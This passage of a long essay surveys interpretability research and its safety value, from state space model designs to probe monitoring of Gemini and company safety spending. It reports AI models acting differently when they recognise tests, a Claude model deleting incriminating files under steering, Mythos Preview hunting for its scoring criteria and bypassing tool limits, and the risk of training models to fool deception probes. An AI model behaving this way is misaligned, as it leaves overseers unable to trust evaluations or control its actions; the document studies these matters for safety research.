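To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small tests related to induction heads. In one, a model reads a string of symbols containing a special marker and, when the marker appears again, has to recall what followed it the first time. In the other, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and has to answer "2". Earlier state space models did poorly on both, and the researchers concluded that these models had trouble remembering what came after a particular event and comparing words in different parts of a text.

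Their new layer, H3, does both by combining two memories with multiplication. The first memory holds the last few words. When the model reads "2", it still contains "a", and a multiplication passes the "2" to the second memory, which can keep it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the "2". The output is *Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*), where *Q*, *K* and *V* are signals computed from the input, SSM_shift is the short memory, SSM_diag is the long one, and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry.

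The table gives the results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The two small tests used two-layer models, and the perplexity figures come from models with about 125 million parameters.

| Type of layer | Induction-head test | Recall of pairs | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (earlier state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
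| Gated State Spaces (earlier state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

On its own, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer. However, the older Gated State Spaces model also beat the transformer when given two attention layers, and came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid. Fu and colleagues then scaled the H3 hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters. The ideas from induction heads may therefore have added little to the larger models, though a comparison at one small size can't settle this. The larger models also relied on a faster algorithm that came from work on hardware, not interpretability.

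*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) extended the H3 design. The researchers describe their tests as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. These included harder versions with larger vocabularies and much longer texts. The Hyena layer alternates multiplications with long convolutions, which combine information from across the whole text, and can repeat this more times than H3. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation and no attention layers. The researchers tested it on language only at sizes below a billion parameters.

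### What became of the two designs

Neither H3 nor Hyena seems to have reached a frontier language model in its original form, but later designs that built on H3 have gone much further. Tri Dao, who worked on both, then developed a third design, Mamba, with Albert Gu. Gu and Dao (2023) observed that earlier state space models update their memory by the same rule for every word, so they can't keep important words while filtering out unimportant ones. Mamba's rule depends on the current word. They drew their intuition partly from the induction-head test and combined H3's block with a standard part of the transformer. By their own measurements, a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

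The chip company NVIDIA now builds large models mostly from Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that combine many Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers, because Mamba-2 needs only a fixed amount of memory while generating text. The largest has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each word or word fragment, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

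Other developers have released similar hybrids. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers four model families, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, with up to 397 billion parameters. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that frontier models already use "linear attention", a related way of using a fixed-size memory. These models combine it with ordinary attention or with attention limited to nearby words.

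The influence of induction heads gets weaker along this line. Gu and Dao also drew on an older tradition of networks with gates that control their memory, and Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear use memory layers of a different type from H3's. The small test may be the more lasting contribution. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (November 2026) still used the induction-head task, which it credits to Fu and colleagues. Such a test lets a researcher reject a weak design before paying to train a full language model on it, which is the kind of help with trial and error that Hobbhahn and Chan described.

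### Using interpretability to train models

H3's designers learned something from interpretability and then built a different network, whereas Goodfire has started using interpretability during training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as facts. Every claim in a long answer is hard to check by hand, so they used the output of lightweight probes as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score.

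Goodfire claims in its summary of *Features as Rewards* that the method reduced hallucinations without unwanted side effects, and that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. Goodfire sells interpretability, so independent replication would be useful. If the result holds up, it is a direct example of interpretability improving a model. Customers want fewer false statements for both commercial and safety reasons.

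In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan considered probes fairly safe to publish because probes don't usually suggest new architectures or training methods. Prasad and colleagues later turned a probe into a training method, so a developer who applies Hobbhahn and Chan's test today should consider what would happen if a reader used a detector as a reward.

*Goodfire and training on interpretability* raises the same danger about Goodfire, that the model could learn to fool the probe. One commenter there partly defended training on interpretability. The commenter thinks some AI designs could safely connect a reward to signals from inside the system, and compares this to compassion in the human brain, but did not endorse Goodfire's version or apply the defence to language models.

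Goodfire calls its wider approach "intentional design", and its main rule is to avoid fighting what the training data teaches. If the data requires a model to learn a concept and a developer blocks one internal direction for it, the model will learn to represent it another way. Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire accept that these methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models today, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

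Publishing a method for training models using probes could do harm even if it never made a model more capable. A careless developer might use it with a probe for deception and release a model that had only learned to deceive without being detected by the probe.

### Whether interpretability has produced a major advance

In a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan gave the usual reply to worries about externalities. He accepted that people had credited interpretability with improvements before, but he knew of none that had contributed to state-of-the-art models or stayed useful as models grew. He thinks the Bitter Lesson applies to almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks. The post had predicted that designs like H3 probably wouldn't become the state of the art.

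Potts disagrees. Besides state space models, his list of improvements includes register tokens, which are extra slots in the input that improved vision transformers, and changes that followed from studies of attention's odd tendency to concentrate on certain words. Part of the dispute is about what counts as interpretability. Potts counts better ways of representing word order as a success for interpretability, whereas in the thread with Chan's comment they were listed among the kinds of added structure that had survived the Bitter Lesson.

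The strongest form of Chan's reply is now hard to defend. Gu and Dao acknowledge that they drew on H3 and the induction-head test, and Mamba's successor makes up much of a model with 550 billion parameters. But I think a weaker version still holds, that no major advance is known to have depended on mechanistic interpretability. Several research traditions led to these hybrid models, and the older Gated State Spaces model did almost as well as H3 once it had two attention layers.

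This version relies on the public record, which is least informative about the companies where a breakthrough would matter most. University researchers such as Fu and colleagues had every reason to acknowledge their inspiration, but a company that used interpretability to train a better model would have good reason to keep quiet. The lack of public examples is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside companies.

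The evidence so far supports publishing most interpretability research, with more caution about general theories and about detectors that a reader might train a model to evade. It doesn't support ending publication across the field, and Soares did not ask for that in 2023.

### Commercial and safety-motivated secrecy

A company might withhold a finding because it fears what careless rivals would do with it, or because it wants to beat those rivals. Outsiders can't tell which reason applies just from the absence of a paper.

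The two motives also tend to apply to the same findings. A general theory that made training ten times cheaper would be both the most dangerous finding to publish and the most valuable to keep secret. In the worked example, it would have a very high *E*, the competitive edge from withholding it. A company could withhold such a finding for sincere safety reasons and still be making the most profitable choice.

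In other cases, the motives lead to different decisions. A company worried only about safety would share a cheap monitor for dangerous behaviour with its rivals, even if keeping it private would give the company a commercial advantage. It would also publish evidence that one of its own products was unsafe, unless the details would help attackers. And if it kept a capability insight secret for safety reasons, it would not use the insight to build a stronger model, in line with the rule of Soares's network.

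Outsiders usually can't check that last point, because they don't see how the company trains its models. An assessor with access to training code and internal research could check it, if the company agreed to include the question in the assessment. Without such a check, the public has only the company's word that it is withholding findings for safety.

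## What looking inside has shown that outside testing did not

The disagreement about interpretability budgets is partly a factual one about whether researchers who study a model's internals find problems they would otherwise have missed. Even when they find a striking problem, somebody still has to check whether a team with the same amount of time but only the model's outputs would have found it too.

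That check is easier when the fault was planted, because the organisers know the answer. In the study where researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and colleagues tried to discover it, each guess could be marked right or wrong. If auditors who can read the activations find such a goal and auditors who can only talk to the model don't, internal access has made the difference. The result still may not hold for a goal that nobody planted, because deliberate training could leave a clearer trace than an accident does. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in a post why their team was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but they counted model auditing among a few "signs of life" for the tool.

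### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The Google DeepMind team had predicted that a classifier built on a few sparse autoencoder features would hold up better than a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. If the autoencoder finds the concepts that a model really uses, the classifier should ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

The team tested this on harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The classifier had to recognise harmful requests even when a jailbreak disguised them, and let through requests that only looked harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous instruction contains. The team trained it on 4,046 examples that included four jailbreaks, then tested it on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks not used in training.

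The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the best single feature of the sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected it to beat the linear probe. Further training of the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

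Some of the trouble arose because the autoencoder discarded information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves, the probe's score on familiar prompts barely changed. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048, as wrong rankings rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20.

The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which appeared only in harmless prompts because all the harmful ones were instructions. The team corrected the data before running the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which would otherwise have learned to rely on the same difference. However, Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods when looking for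 flaws of this kind. They also found that sparse autoencoders did better on occasional datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary classifiers brought no consistent improvement.

A single failed task is weak evidence against a method. "Harmful intent" may be a fuzzy mixture that no small set of features could capture, even in a perfect autoencoder, and Smith and colleagues say their own result would not have been enough to change their plans. They changed course because other groups were reporting failures at the same time in probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model. The clear successes mostly involved simple concepts in rather artificial settings, although Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting biological misuse. The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find cases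 where they beat the alternatives. The team stopped trying to improve them but kept them for exploring unexplained failures.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check how many an autoencoder has found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to take apart than artificial ones, but the figure should worry a company that wants to clear a model by reading through its list of features.

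The Google DeepMind experiment compared probes with sparse autoencoders, both of which use a model's activations, but it didn't include a classifier that read only the prompts. The results give a developer a good reason to choose probes over sparse autoencoders for this task, but they can't show that either method works better than outside testing.

### Test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that impressed Nanda is the best-known case of internal methods correcting a behavioural score. The model misbehaved in none of 100 invented scenarios that tempted it, for example, to delete evidence against itself. In over 80% of its answers, it also wrote that the situation looked like a test, so anyone who read them had reason to be suspicious without looking inside the model. The answers couldn't show whether recognising the test caused the good behaviour, or whether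 the model also recognised tests without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot of the model from late in training, then compared feature activity in an early snapshot and the finished model. Features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text had become much more active on the scenarios designed to tempt the model, while feature activity had hardly changed on ordinary documents. This suggested that the model had learned during training to represent these scenarios as artificial.

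The researchers then collected 14 directions that might be involved in recognising a test. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and the other four were differences between the activations on two contrasting prompts, including the one Nanda described. The researchers suppressed each direction in turn and ran the scenarios again.

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose for some directions and stayed at zero for others. Most rates were between 0% and 5%, and the highest was 8–9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features with the same strength. The model then mentioned tests slightly less but never misbehaved, so the effect probably didn't come just from disturbing the network.

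The 8–9% figure needs some care. It is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers adjusted the strength of the suppression by hand to get the largest effect that left the answers coherent. The effect also varied a great deal between tests:

| Test | Mentioned being tested | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with recognition suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
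| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the sabotage test, "a few percent" means one or a few answers out of 50. Even when its ability to recognize tests was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and usually did better. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* stresses that the results don't suggest a secretly misaligned model. Anthropic concluded that the improvement was partly real and partly due to the model recognizing tests.

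Suppressing a feature shows how the model behaves when it is interfered with, which may differ from what the feature normally does. The researchers therefore also checked whether the features predicted behaviour when left alone. They took 1,000 answers from an earlier snapshot of the model, which misbehaved more often, and looked at those that didn't mention a test. Feature activity was only slightly better than chance at predicting which of these were misaligned, so the features are at most a small part of the explanation.

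In one published transcript, the model works for a company whose compliance scan is about to expose the model's own misconduct. Normally it refuses to delete the incriminating files. With its recognition of tests suppressed, it deletes them while doing its routine tasks, without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic accepts that the suppression may simply have damaged the model's reasoning in such cases. The researchers also don't know the mechanism behind the overall effect. They point out that it needn't involve scheming, because a situation that looks like a test might just remind the model of its principles.

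The experiment required internal access, but a scenario realistic enough not to look like a test might have led to the same conclusion from outside. Anthropic took the results as a strong argument for more realistic tests. However, such scenarios are hard to write, and the tester can never be sure that the model did not detect the test. The internal method gave a rough estimate of the problem using the tests Anthropic already had.

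### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the model's internal activations to pick out worrying transcripts, because reinforcement learning produces far more transcripts than people can read. According to the model's system card, the researchers listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and cheating on a task's scoring, and found sparse autoencoder features that matched them. They regularly sampled transcripts and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set.

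A threshold like that produces many false alarms. If the researchers monitored 50 unrelated features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would set off at least one. A feature for deception may also be active because the model is reading about deception or writing a story with a liar in it. Another Claude model therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, and people reviewed the most concerning of the rest.

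In one flagged episode, the model searched the computer's files for its scoring criteria and found them, while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, it couldn't finish a task in a web browser with the tools available, so it opened the list of installed applications and used it to run commands directly. Features for "security bypass" and stealthy investigation were active as it did this.

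Both episodes were visible in the transcripts, which included the search commands and the commands run outside the browser tools. An ordinary monitor that read the transcripts could have flagged them. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its flagged episodes such a monitor would have missed, so the examples show that feature monitoring works but not that it improves on reading the transcripts.

A third episode is a better example. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the exercise left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. This solved the task, and a monitor reading the transcript might well have let it pass. But while the model was considering emptying the files, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic worried that rewarding such an answer could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally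 binding. The label comes from the kinds of text that activate the feature, so it isn't evidence that the model felt guilty.

Anthropic had never before monitored training on this scale, and it fixed some of the problems that the monitoring revealed. It never used feature activity as a reward, which avoids the danger Amodei described with his hidden exam. Anthropic has also used feature monitoring to investigate cases where a Claude model left out concerning information during alignment tests.

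The researchers also studied why early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions that users hadn't asked for. Features related to breaking rules were often active during these actions, which suggests that the model represented them as transgressions. Directions associated with positive emotions grew stronger shortly before the actions. Adding these directions to the activations made the actions more likely, while adding directions for negative emotions or for careful, systematic thinking made them less likely. A tester who saw only the outputs would probably not have guessed that positive emotion directions were linked to destructive actions. Anthropic traced some of this behaviour to training data that rewarded it, but had trouble linking the changes to more general internal mechanisms.

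To detect when the model recognised a test, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a copy of an earlier version of the model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card, the descriptions showed the model treating the situation as a safety test in about 6.5% of turns in the alignment audit without any sign of it in the text, so reading the transcripts could not have revealed it. Anthropic warns that the tool can invent details, and counts a concept as solid evidence only when it appears repeatedly. Anthropic classes the verbaliser as "non-mechanistic" because it describes what the activations seem to represent, not how the network computes anything from them.

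There is no public evidence that findings from inside the model changed Anthropic's decision on whether to release Mythos Preview or Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its skill at attacking software, which it measured from outside by setting the model tasks. *Claude Mythos*, a review of the system card, explains that anyone with a credit card could otherwise have obtained unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. *Overview*, from the same set of notes, also gives cybersecurity as the reason and reports that the model solved every problem in Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Anthropic did put Sonnet 4.5 on sale, and described the model's inflated test score in its system card.

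### Probes on Gemini

Google now monitors Gemini with probes, which read the model's internal activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the ones Google uses. A language model that reads every request can also detect these, but a probe needs far less compute because it uses activations Gemini has already produced.

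Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A student may also ask how a famous break-in exploited a software flaw. Long prompts make detection harder, since Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and one harmful sentence can sit among several complete software projects.

An ordinary linear probe gives each token a score *w·xⱼ* and averages the scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a million-token prompt contains a 100-token attack, and each attack token scores 10 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.001, so the attack barely registers. The researchers' preferred probe instead takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which in this example is 10 however long the prompt is.

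The table shows some of the results. The last column combines nine kinds of error and counts flagging an ordinary harmless request ten times as heavily as missing an attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the disguised attacks by hiding each request in a story.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Disguised attacks missed | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (average) | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
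| Preferred probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

The linear probe's failure on long prompts limits what can be concluded from its near-perfect score in the Gemma experiment, which used short prompts and jailbreaks that were new to the probe but of familiar kinds. Judging a prompt by its highest-scoring stretch can cause false alarms, because a million harmless tokens offer many chances for one stretch to look suspicious. One probe of this type caught every attack hidden in a long prompt but also flagged 82% of long harmless ones. The researchers could instead have trained an existing type of probe on long prompts, but that would have made training 22 times as expensive.

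Kramár and colleagues' main table doesn't support their claim that one of their probes outperformed all the language models. That probe's combined error was 2.50%, while Gemini Flash's was 2.04%. The margins of error are wide, so the probes and the larger Gemini models probably perform about equally well. The difference in cost is much clearer, since a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

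The best results came from using a probe to decide the clear cases and a language model to read only the requests whose probe scores fell between two thresholds. One combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. A company could reasonably fund probe research for these gains, even if the probes never caught anything a language model would miss.

Neither approach is secure against a determined attacker. The preferred probe missed over 40% of the disguised attacks, and Flash missed about a fifth. The researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting. They tested only what users send to Gemini, not its replies.

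Probe research is becoming easier to automate. One team gave a simple probe to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After trying about 2,500 designs, AlphaEvolve had closed roughly half the gap between that probe and the best performance the team thought possible. This kind of search needs a score to improve, so it suits probe design much better than open-ended attempts to understand a network.

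### Whether neurons are readable after all

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on reading individual neurons too early. The superposition hypothesis had led them to untangle networks with sparse autoencoders before studying them. If most neurons are readable as they are, that expensive first step is unnecessary, and full understanding looks more achievable.

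Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from old examples. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years it was a standard illustration of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. He now thinks it detects a pointed shape. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

For other puzzling neurons he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training, each related to an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might think its meanings were unrelated.

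Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model that much of the early research relied on. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. He added ordinary improvements in network design, without changing the model's size or training data, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This supports his view that poor design caused much of the difficulty in interpreting the original model.

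The claims about language models attracted the most attention. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 5,200 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons (1.7%) as interpretable. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, he estimates that about 90% have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

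GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes entirely from better tools and a different standard. The old figure is the share of neurons that the project's own automated measure rated interpretable, and the new one is an estimate of the share that have one main meaning. The figures therefore don't show progress from 1.7% to 90%.

Cammarata's example of a neuron for the *Titanic* shows that the same neuron could count as a success on one measure and a failure on another. The neuron is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Anyone who counts only its strong activity will find one meaning. But the description "*Titanic*" would score lower on a test that required it to predict all of the neuron's activity, including the weak activity.

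The 90% figure comes from a different model and uses a different standard than the 70% figure. It also counts "poles" instead of neurons, treating a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity separately. A neuron with one meaning at each pole would pass twice, whereas a count of whole neurons might record it as having two meanings. Random variation in which 500 neurons were chosen adds only about 4 percentage points of uncertainty either way to the 70%. Cammarata discloses most of this. He calls the estimates preliminary, explains that they depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single thing, and says he included a number partly because early readers wanted one.

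A more basic difficulty is that whatever objects activate a neuron, someone with enough imagination can usually find a description that covers them after the fact. A description deserves more trust if it predicts something the researcher hasn't yet seen.

Goodfire's follow-up in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), ran tests of this kind on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity each time the model ran, and its average error at predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Most of what the neurons contribute to predicting ordinary text therefore seems to come from their strong activity, which is also the easiest to describe.

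AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are fairly convincing evidence that the descriptions are at least partly accurate.

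Random text is an easy comparison, though. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "Colorado" will easily separate its passages from random ones, but it would take passages about Utah or the Rocky Mountains to test whether the description is precise. In a stricter test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity, the range where the descriptions work best, with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this way.

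Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. Their examples include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. A summary that leaves out the tornadoes would be right nearly all the time, but it would miss the kind of rare case that worries Hendrycks and Hiscott. Switching off the weak activity could cause a similar problem, because a small rise in average error could hide a large change in a few unusual situations.

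Nanda's objection would apply even if every neuron's description were perfect. He told the Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Most pairs presumably have no special meaning, but a list of what each neuron does can't show which ones do.

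Goodfire's method partly answers the objection. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, so they study small circuits as well as single neurons. This could reveal that the neurons for points and socks feed into the same later step. It wouldn't guarantee that researchers had found every such combination, and Nanda doubts that anyone can guarantee that.

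It is also unclear how far the results extend. Cammarata reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters, including the open model Kimi K3, but the detailed measurements come from a much smaller one. An anonymous OpenAI employee thought the essay might come to be seen as a major moment in scientific history, but OpenAI has considered buying Goodfire, so independent replication would be stronger evidence than this praise. Because the Qwen models are open, any university group with enough computing power can attempt a replication.

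So far this research has produced a better description of networks, but researchers have not used it to catch a model deceiving anyone or to find a fault that behavioural tests had missed. If the descriptions hold up, they should make it easier to look for such deception and faults, which is a fair reason to fund more of the work.

### What each result needed

The table sorts the findings by whether the model's outputs could have revealed them and by the internal method that was enough.

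| Finding | Could outputs alone have revealed it? | Internal method that was enough |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests to Gemma 2 | Not tested | Linear probe |
| Sonnet 4.5's test score was too good | Suspected from its answers, but not measured | Subtracting the difference between two prompts |
| Rule-breaking while training Mythos Preview | Probably, in the clearest examples | Sparse autoencoder features |
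| Mythos Preview recognising tests silently | No | Activation verbaliser |
| Cyberattack requests to Gemini | Yes, at a far higher cost | Improved probe |

Only the findings about models recognizing tests clearly depended on internal access, because the models often didn't write down that they recognized a test. These findings are also among the most useful here, since unreliable tests undermine the rest of a developer's safety evidence. Anthropic recommends making "white-box audits" a standard part of pre-release testing, and its own results support this.

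None of the findings in the table depended on a mechanistic explanation. The researchers detected or changed a pattern of activity without working out how the network produced it. Sparse autoencoders helped find some of the patterns, including the growth of suspicion about fake content in Sonnet 4.5, which nobody had specified in advance. A linear probe can't do that because the researcher has to decide what it should look for. This ability to discover unspecified patterns is probably the best remaining argument for the more exploratory tools.

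The results that did depend on explaining how a model works, such as the California swap and OpenAI's prediction that a small sparse model would misjudge long lists, concern narrower problems. Nobody has yet published a comparable prediction about a dangerous behaviour in a frontier model. Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods suit the important failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

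Simple methods have had an advantage in these comparisons because researchers mostly chose tasks with a known target and a score. A developer that wants to block cyberattacks can collect examples and train a probe, but this isn't possible when it doesn't know what is wrong with its model. Even then, explaining the network isn't always the quickest remedy. When the linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, Kramár and colleagues solved the problem by changing how the probe combined its scores, without having to find out how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

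## How much developers invest

People who measure AI companies' safety work from outside have mostly counted papers and staff, which leave more public traces than budgets do. The companies are secretive even about staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, set out to learn how many people at the leading developers work on safety. The companies declined to tell her, according to the full text of her column, which appeared as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

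In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised to use 20% of its computing power on safety research. Within a year it had dissolved the team, and both leaders had left. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on AGI safety were gone by August 2024. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise in full, outsiders would not have known how much computing power went to interpretability, because the 20% covered every kind of safety research.

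Company accounts may soon provide a little more information about spending. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. A listed American company has to report what it spends on research and development, but it doesn't have to divide the total by topic. If a company spent $10 billion on research, including $100 million on interpretability, doubling the interpretability budget would raise the total by 1%. An investor reading the accounts couldn't tell that increase from a change in the price of processors.

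### Counting papers

In a 2024 review, Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on technical safety that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classed 19 of these, or 24%, as mechanistic interpretability. Only research on improving human feedback had more, with 31 papers. Robustness, which means keeping a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs, had 10, and safety evaluations had 9.

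Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers counted in the review, but its exact share is uncertain because the review gives two totals. The text credits Anthropic with "12 out of the 17 papers in this category", while the section's heading gives 19. The 17 is most likely left over from an earlier version, which omitted some papers because of a fault in the code. If the correction simply added two papers, Anthropic wrote between 12 and 14 of the 19, or 63% to 74%, depending on how many of the two were its own.

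The 24% is also uncertain because Delaney and colleagues gave each paper a single category, and some papers fit several. A study that uses probes to detect when a model is lying could count as interpretability or as "honest AI", a category with three papers. Moving three papers out of interpretability would lower its share to 20%, and moving three in would raise it to about 28%.

Secrecy affects some categories more than others. Delaney and colleagues think publishing interpretability research raises relatively few problems, whereas companies have good reason to hide some robustness research from people who attack their models. If the companies had published all their interpretability papers but only half of their robustness papers, the true total would be 90, and interpretability's share would be 21%. The count also leaves out research that companies share publicly without writing a paper,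 which probably lowers Anthropic's figure because its interpretability team publishes many small findings as informal updates.

A larger survey covers more companies but says less about interpretability. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. About 2,540 came from the companies, and 383 of those, or 15%, concerned safety and reliability. (The survey gives the companies' total as 2,157, but its figures add up to 9,439 only if that number excludes the safety papers.)

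Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "testing" and "interpretability", then used a language model to check which papers belonged and sort them into eight categories. One category, "interpretability and transparency", is much broader than mechanistic interpretability because it includes any method of explaining a model's behaviour or making its decisions clearer. The breakdown by company is a chart that omits the numbers for small categories, so it can't be used to update the 2024 count.

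The survey is more useful for comparing the companies' total published output. The table covers all their papers on generative AI, whether or not they concern safety, and credits each company in proportion to its share of the authors.

| Company | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
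| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |

Google DeepMind has by far the most papers, while OpenAI leads in citations per paper. Citation counts can give more weight to important work, but a single missing paper can change them a great deal. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their data appear to omit about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. Meta's figures are probably too low as well, because the researchers did not collect papers from its website.

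If Anthropic wrote at least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers in the 2024 count, Google DeepMind wrote at most 7. Twelve papers are about 19% of Anthropic's total of 62, while seven are less than 1% of Google DeepMind's 969. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods and treat shared authorship differently, and the survey's figure for Google DeepMind includes papers from the rest of Google. But the gap is wide enough that interpretability almost certainly made up a much larger share of Anthropic's published research. Anthropic may still have spent less on interpretability than Google DeepMind if its total research budget was much smaller.

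The number of papers credited to a company also depends on how authorship is counted. Delaney and colleagues credit a company with a paper if it appears on the company's website or if the first author works there, while Strauss and colleagues credit the company with a fraction of the paper equal to its share of the authors. If a paper on no company's website has ten authors and only the first is from OpenAI, OpenAI gets one paper under the first rule and a tenth of a paper under the second. If instead the other nine are from OpenAI, it gets nothing under the first rule and nine-tenths of a paper under the second.

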